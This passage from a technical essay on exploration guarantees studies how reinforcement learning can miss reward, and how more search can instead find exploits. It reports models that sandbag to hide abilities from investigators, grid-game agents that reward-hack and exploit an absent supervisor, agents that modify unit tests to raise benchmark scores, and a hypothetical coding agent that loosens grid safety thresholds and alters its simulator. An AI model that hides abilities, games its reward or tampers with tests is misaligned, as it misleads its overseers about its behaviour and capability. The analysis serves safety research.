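With little data, a simple policy can be favored over a more complex one that earns more. The better policy becomes favored when n/log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in G. If it earns 0.01 more per episode and its λ is higher by 20, the change comes after about 20,000 episodes. If it earns only 0.001 more, the change comes after about 250,000. Reward could therefore stay flat for a long time before rising suddenly.

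Elliott and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner but collected the cheese on the way if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change in behavior, the suboptimality gap fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose, as the theory predicted.

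The grid has only 14,520 possible starting states, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the best possible reward exactly. λ alone would not have shown whether training was finished. The first policy's estimated λ was about 28, which gave no indication that two better policies would follow. The theory also describes an idealised learner, and exactly how it relates to ordinary gradient training is still an open problem.

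### Rare outputs and unusual inputs

A developer can calculate the exact probability that a language model will produce a given response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, even if the result is one in a trillion. But the developer doesn't know which responses would earn a high reward, and there are far too many to add up their probabilities.

Low-probability estimation is a way to estimate how often a network would produce a rare kind of output without waiting for one to appear. Suppose a model uses an unusual proof method whenever some internal score rises above a threshold. In 10,000 samples, the score never crosses the threshold and averages six standard deviations below it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model uses the method about once in a billion tries. Ordinary sampling would need billions of responses to measure that rate.

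The estimate's weak point is its assumption of a bell curve. If one prompt in a million activates a separate mechanism that always leads to the method, the true rate is 1,000 times the estimate. A sample of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, so the bell curve would still seem to fit.

A heuristic explanation is meant to improve such estimates. It is a formal account of how the parts of a network produce its behaviour, less strict than a proof but precise enough to calculate with. An account that included the separate mechanism would give the right rate even if no sample had activated it. Buhl and colleagues suggest using heuristic explanations to predict whether training stopped because it reached an equilibrium or because exploration failed. This requires much more than estimating the probability of one kind of output, because the explanation would also have to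 predict how the network would change with further training.

Developers can also look for inputs that make the model behave differently. Pfau describes a model that does well on all the usual problems but has learned a counterargument it isn't using, or would behave badly on some similar input. A prompt that made the model use the counterargument would be direct evidence of missed reward, provided the prompt didn't give the answer away. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a prompt containing a French–English dictionary doesn't show that the model had already learned French.

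In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, the investigators tested worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses. One of the sandbagging models improved less than some honest ones, and several irrelevant prompts improved honest models. Prompts like these would also be very unlikely to contain a random password. Pfau thinks an efficient search would need to use the network's internals.

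The investigators also used probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. They trained the probes on true and false statements given to the model after an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The probes gave high scores to one sandbagging model on many tasks, and did better than anything else the team tried before it could train the models. But they also reacted to harmless habits that the first team had added as distractions, such as frequent double negatives. The investigators didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, and so missed a model that the probes had correctly flagged.

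### Planting something to find

Developers can measure how well a check works by hiding a high-reward behaviour in a model and seeing whether the check finds it. They should also run the check on models with nothing hidden, as Taylor and colleagues did. For an exploration guarantee, those controls should include small problems like the mouse and the cheese, where researchers can calculate the best possible reward and so confirm that the policy hasn't missed a better option.

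Reinforcement learning never restored Clay and colleagues' film quotation in the models trained to avoid it, and the quotation would make a simple test of a second search. The unmodified Qwen2-7B wrote it 3.52% of the time, so best-of-256 sampling from that model would find it in more than 99.9% of attempts. The unmodified Qwen3-8B never wrote it in 10,000 tries, so best-of-256 sampling from that model would probably find it in less than 8% of attempts. The result depends almost entirely on which model the developers sample from, and without a planted answer they might not know which model was the better choice.

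Researchers can also plant behaviour to learn which checks fail together. *Exploration Hacking* reports that supervised training on correct examples restored abilities that further reinforcement learning had not. A developer who had checked the first training run only with a second run of the same kind would have gained false confidence in its result.

The number of tests matters too. In the main game that Taylor and colleagues ran, one correct example of the right task exposed both sandbagging models. That result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 22%. To show at the same confidence level that a check finds at least 95% of planted behaviours, developers would need 59 successes in a row. Taylor and colleagues say they can't offer statistical guarantees from so few models.

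Those 59 behaviours would also have to resemble what training might miss. An ability that researchers have recently taught a model to hide may be unusually easy to recover, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that hidden abilities that arise naturally may be less prominent in the network. Developers could make the test harder by planting different kinds of behaviour, hiding some from early in training, and having people search without knowing what was planted. They could then report the compute each search used and the detection rate for each kind of behaviour, since a check that finds nearly every suppressed quotation may still find very few unfamiliar proof methods.

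## What more exploration does when the reward is wrong

The checks described so far look for reward that training missed. An exploration guarantee shows that a policy nearly maximises the reward function, but not that the reward function captures what the developers want. If it is only a proxy, a more thorough search can make the result worse.

Suppose a checker scores responses to one problem. One response in a thousand is excellent and scores 1. One in a million is worthless but contains a trick that fools the checker into giving it 1.1. All the others are worthless and score 0. Best-of-n returns whichever response scores highest:

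| Responses drawn | Chance of finding an excellent one | Chance of finding the exploit | Chance of returning an excellent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 7,000 | 99.9% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 90% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 63% | 37% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.005% |

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. Once a policy writes an excellent response nearly every time, most groups of eight responses have equal scores and produce no update. If one of the eight is the exploit, GRPO divides by a very small standard deviation and gives the exploit a weight of about +2.6. This is the same weight a single correct answer gets among seven failures, although the exploit scores only 0.1 higher than the other responses in its group.

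Under this checker, a policy that always writes an excellent response has a suboptimality gap of 0.1, and a policy that always uses the exploit has a gap of zero. A developer who required a gap of at most 0.05 would have to reject the good policy and keep searching until training found the exploit.

### Accurate on average, wrong at the top

The checker in this example is very accurate by ordinary standards. It is off by 1.1 on one response in a million, so its root-mean-square error over the base model's responses is about 0.001. A test on 10,000 random responses would have a 99% chance of finding no error.

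Reward models, which learn to predict human preferences, have the same problem on a larger scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a reward model can predict well on the responses it was trained on and still lead to bad behaviour once the policy produces different ones. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), the reward model has to extrapolate rather than interpolate as the policy moves away from its starting point.

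Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what this costs best-of-n. Let ε_RM be the reward model's root-mean-square error over the base model's responses. Let C measure coverage: it is the ratio of a good policy's probability to the base model's, averaged over the good policy's responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with n draws the loss of true reward compared with the good policy is at most about

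C/n + √n · ε_RM,

without constants and logarithms. The first term falls because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second rises because more draws also reach rarer errors, which can be larger. An error of size s that affects one response in n adds only s²/n to the mean squared error, so it can be as large as √n · ε_RM without making the reward model look any worse on average.

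With C = 64 and ε_RM = 0.001, each term is 0.04 at 1,600 draws. At a million draws the first term is negligible but the second is 1, so the bound allows all the reward to be lost. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss actually grows at this rate. They also prove that no method with access only to the base model and the reward model can guarantee a loss below about ¼ · √C · ε_RM, or 0.002 here. More sampling can't lower that floor, because it comes from the reward model's error.

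### Optimism under a learned reward

Optimism about untried options works when trying one reveals its true reward. But trying a response under a fixed reward model only returns that model's score. If the score is too high, nothing corrects it, and the learner keeps choosing the overrated response.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that optimism and pessimism are the same formula with opposite signs. Suppose that the reward of a response is uncertain, with a bell-curve distribution that has mean μ and standard deviation σ. If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the base model, the learner should act as though the reward were

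μ + σ²/2β for an optimist, or μ − σ²/2β for a pessimist.

With β = 0.1, a familiar response with μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1 is worth 0.85 to the optimist and 0.75 to the pessimist. An unusual response with μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.3 is worth 1.05 to the optimist and 0.15 to the pessimist. The optimist therefore chooses the unusual response and the pessimist avoids it. The unusual response might be a new proof method or an exploit, and σ cannot be used to tell which.

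Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turned an exploration bonus into a penalty. In the original method, a small network learns to predict the output of a fixed network on inputs the learner has seen. It predicts badly on unfamiliar inputs, and the learner gets a bonus proportional to the error. Yu and colleagues subtracted the error from the reward model's score instead. They then tested best-of-n with a language model of 3 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy at the best number of draws, followed by accuracy at 512 draws:

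| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from extra draws. But on two of the three tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most predictable response worked best. This reward model apparently did more harm than good on those tests, so the results provide little evidence about how much caution would help with a better one.

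### How far a reward can be pushed

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of responses, then trained a policy on the scores of one of these smaller models. The gold reward rose and then fell, while the score used in training kept rising.

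"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that, for best-of-n, the gain in gold reward follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted constants. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β). The formula was chosen using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent bell-curve noise with the same variance as the true reward. A response that scores 4 points above average then has an expected true reward 2 points above average. Selecting higher scores still raises the true reward, but only by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that a different kind of error must be involved. A few responses with badly inflated scores, like the exploit, would cause the fall.

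They didn't find a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the reward model learns from M comparisons, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If the policy's KL divergence from the base model is K, the gain in true reward is at most

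σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4 and the gain is at most 3.6σ. Best-of-n reaches a divergence of 6.4 with about 1,600 draws, and searching longer can't raise the limit on the gain. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise that limit only to 4.7σ. Because p is hard to know for a real dataset, the formula is more useful for showing how the limit grows than for setting a budget.

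Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold reward reached. For their smallest reward model, a curve proportional to log M fitted about as well as one proportional to √log M. With either curve, the amount of search a reward model can support grows very slowly with the amount of data used to train it.

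In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed, imperfect reward. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the designers' preferences the reward must contain for the result to be safe. The bound grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about, because the reward then has to identify many safe alternatives. Suppose that safety requires an average value of 0.5, maximising a reward unrelated to anyone's preferences gives about 0.001, and no outcome can be achieved more than one time in a billion. The reward must then contain about 4 billion bits of information about the designers' preferences.

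Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is a very strong assumption, since people who dislike one kind of blackout will dislike similar ones. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, but the groups of outcomes must still be independent of one another. They also prove that a reward with little information can be useful if the agent optimises it only weakly. Their results therefore match the direction of the measured effect, in which some search helps and too much can do harm.

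### Observed and hidden rewards

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used GRPO to train language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid games. The models learned from an observed reward and never received the hidden reward, which measured what the games' designers intended. The prompts gave the grid and the available moves but not the goal.

In the game Boat Race, the boat is supposed to complete laps of a circuit and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models instead learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. The two largest ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that completed laps without training on the game, averaged 24.07 observed and 48.42 hidden. Both policies would satisfy an exploration guarantee with a tolerance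 of three points of observed reward, although only Qwen3-235B-Thinking's policy completes laps.

In another game, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always includes it. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40, roughly the estimated maximum, and a hidden reward of about 25, though its training stopped before it fully converged. Before training, none of these models showed such a difference between the two rewards.

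Çağatan and Zhao describe both results as failures of exploration, because the models settled on the exploit before they had tried the intended behaviour. This is plausible for Boat Race, where laps seem to earn slightly more reward than the exploit. It is doubtful for Absent Supervisor, where the safe route is longer and the shortcut carries no penalty when the supervisor is away. A learner that had tried both routes would still have a reason to take the shortcut.

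Experiments that encouraged more exploration support this reading. For Absent Supervisor, Çağatan and Zhao changed the prompt to tell the model to consider unexplored regions and question whether the obvious move was best. This only delayed the exploit: the model explored more at first, but settled on the same policy as before once it found the shortcut. A small entropy bonus made no difference in either game, and a bonus ten times as large made the model's output incoherent.

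Larger models also exploited the games without any training on them. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.09 and a hidden reward of 13.39. In Boat Race, it noted in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth, then kept doing so. Some of these failures come from missing instructions. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, which was still less than half of what the Thinking version earned without that instruction.

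Leading models do similar things in real programming work. UK AISI cites a 2025 report by METR, which evaluates AI models, as evidence that recent models knowingly subvert what users want in coding tasks. Marklund and colleagues mention 2026 reports of agents that modified unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark scores. A model that can edit the tests can get full marks without solving the task, and a complete search of its options would include editing them.

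### Remedies that forgo reward

The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting from the base model. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the base model's probability for each response by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example with the exploit, this gives:

| Penalty weight β | Worthless, scores 0 | Excellent, scores 1 | Exploit, scores 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
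| 0.2 | 87% | 13% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | under 0.01% | 99% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | 4% | 96% |

A penalty weight of 0.05 works very well here. The policy then scores about 1.00 on average, although 1.1 is possible, and the penalty protects the developers because it keeps the policy from gaining that last 0.1. The right weight depends on how rare the exploit is and how far its score exceeds the best honest one, which developers don't know in advance. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, and it did not improve gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy.

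Huang and colleagues instead use a penalty based on the χ² divergence. Above a threshold, a response's probability then rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially. In the example, the chance of an excellent response stays at about 90% or more over a thousandfold range of penalty weights, compared with about a fivefold range for the KL penalty. They prove that the method's guarantee is the best possible, up to constants, and doesn't worsen as the number of draws grows. Yu and colleagues object that the method is too conservative in practice, because it penalises all unusual responses, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

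Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Suppose eight of ten models give a response 1 and the other two give it 0. The average is 0.8 and the lowest score is 0. Subtracting a multiple of the variance, as in the pessimist's formula with β = 0.1, gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues derive an exact version for distributions that aren't bell curves, which gives 0.16. None of these rules helps if all ten models have learned from the same data that longer answers are better, because their scores will then be wrong in the same way.

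Developers can also limit the search. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods that tune the number of draws so that sampling stops before exploits dominate. In the example, the best stopping point is about 7,000 draws. Finding that point requires some measure of true reward, such as careful human review of a sample.

A developer who uses any of these remedies can't also claim that the policy has exhausted the high-reward options under the original score. The policy could still have exhausted them under the penalised score, but unclaimed reward would then be weaker evidence that a model is withholding something. If the penalty should leave about 0.1 unclaimed, a model that deliberately withholds a little reward is hard to distinguish from one that is responding to the penalty.

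Developers can reduce this conflict by separating the search for high-reward responses from the training of the final policy. They can search optimistically, have people examine the unusual responses that score well, and correct the reward. If they then train the final policy cautiously on the corrected reward, it should learn fewer of the exploits found during the search.

### What exploration can still do

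Buhl and colleagues write that exploration guarantees are "much more useful if we are confident in our reward ...", and that with a bad reward function, more exploration doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes. They don't say the guarantees are useful only with a trusted reward, so exploration could still have at least three uses when the reward is flawed.

A search that is dangerous as a training method is an efficient way to find exploits in the reward before deployment. In the example, ten million draws would contain about 10,000 excellent responses and about ten copies of the exploit, which would rank highest because they score 1.1. A person who read the ten or twenty highest-scoring responses would almost certainly find the problem, whereas someone who read a thousand random ones would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

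Marklund and colleagues give an example where this would be valuable. A coding agent maintains the software of a power grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. If a search in an isolated copy of the system found this policy first, the developers could correct the reward before anyone lost power.

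UK AISI warns that developers who repeatedly fix the exploits they notice are likely to leave the ones that are harder to catch. Suppose a reward function has 100 exploits and reviewers recognise 90 of them. Once developers fix those 90, the remaining ten all fool the reviewers, and further training will favour them. The search has made the reward more accurate on average, but the next review will find nothing and may give false confidence.

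**Measuring what a system can do.** UK AISI points out that if models can hold back during training, a practical amount of training may fail to bring out their full abilities. To find out whether a model can break into a test network, developers need a score that detects successful break-ins. The highest-scoring behaviour can be something nobody wants, as long as the developers keep the trained model contained.

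For a safety test, a checker that is too generous is better than one that is too strict. Suppose the trained model succeeds in 12% of attempts according to the checker, and a guarantee limits any further improvement to 5 percentage points, so the model could score at most 17%. If the checker sometimes counts a failed attempt as a success but never does the reverse, the model's true success rate cannot exceed 17% either. If the checker misses some real successes, the model may be able to succeed more often than that. However, a model that learned to fake success could push the limit too high to be useful, even with a generous checker.

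In small problems, reward-free exploration gathers data good enough to plan for any later reward function, so the data can be reused after the reward is corrected. Reuse is simpler with a language model. If developers keep the ten million responses from the example and repair the checker, they can rescore the responses without generating new ones. The exploits then score 0, and about 10,000 excellent responses remain to train on.

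The value of the stored data depends on which policy produced them. A policy that uses the exploit 99.99% of the time would leave at most about 1,000 excellent responses in ten million, and possibly none. Samples from the base model or from early in training are more likely to be useful under a corrected reward. But they don't provide a full reward-free guarantee for a language model, because the corrected reward might give its highest score to a response that was never sampled.

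### How much trust is enough

A trusted reward doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the trained policy's average score is within ε of the best possible. Let a be the amount by which the score overstates the true value of the trained policy's responses, on average, and let b be the amount by which it understates the value of the truly best policy. Then

true suboptimality gap ≤ ε + a + b.

If ε = 0.02, a = 0.05 and b = 0.03, the policy's true reward is within 0.1 of the best possible. For the policy that always uses the exploit, a is 1.1, so the bound is uninformative even if ε is zero.

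For safety, a matters much more than b, because training reinforces any bad behaviour that the score overvalues. If the score undervalues an unfamiliar proof method, the policy may never learn it and the developers lose something useful. Developers can estimate a after training by sampling responses from the final policy and having experts judge them carefully. If the experts examine 300 responses and find no inflated scores, the rate of inflated scores is probably below 1%. This works only for tasks that experts can judge given enough time.

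Before training, developers usually know only how accurate the reward model is on typical responses. The analysis by Huang and colleagues implies that its average error on another policy's responses is at most √C · ε_RM, where C is now the average probability ratio between that policy and the base model. With ε_RM = 0.001, the error is at most 0.1 if C is 10,000 but could be as large as 1 if C is a million. The further the policy moves from the base model, the more accurate the reward model has to be. Developers can estimate C for a trained policy because they can calculate both probabilities for any response it writes, but a few extreme ratios may make the estimate unreliable.

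In the debates that Buhl and colleagues propose, the reward depends on a judge, whose random errors they expect to average out during training. Suppose the judge picks the wrong winner 20% of the time, whatever the arguments. The right answer still earns 0.8 on average and the wrong one 0.2, so the best policy doesn't change. But a wrong answer now lowers the expected reward by only 0.6 instead of 1, so a model whose average reward is 0.03 below the best possible could be wrong on up to 5% of questions instead of 3%.

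Systematic errors are more serious. If some false argument always convinces the judge on 2% of questions, the highest-scoring policy may answer all of those questions falsely, and no amount of exploration would remove those errors. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring such errors with trial debates in fields like mathematics, where researchers can compare the judge's decisions with known answers. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other fields, and that nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough.

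The trial debates would also have to include debaters that look for the judge's weaknesses. Suppose ordinary debaters use a misleading argument that would work on any question only once in a million debates. A trial of 1,000 debates would almost certainly not include it, but a debater that had discovered it in training could use it every time. The relevant error rate is therefore the one that remains after a search for exploits at least as thorough as training. Showing that this search missed few exploits also requires an exploration guarantee, and a model that withheld an exploit during the search could still use it after deployment.
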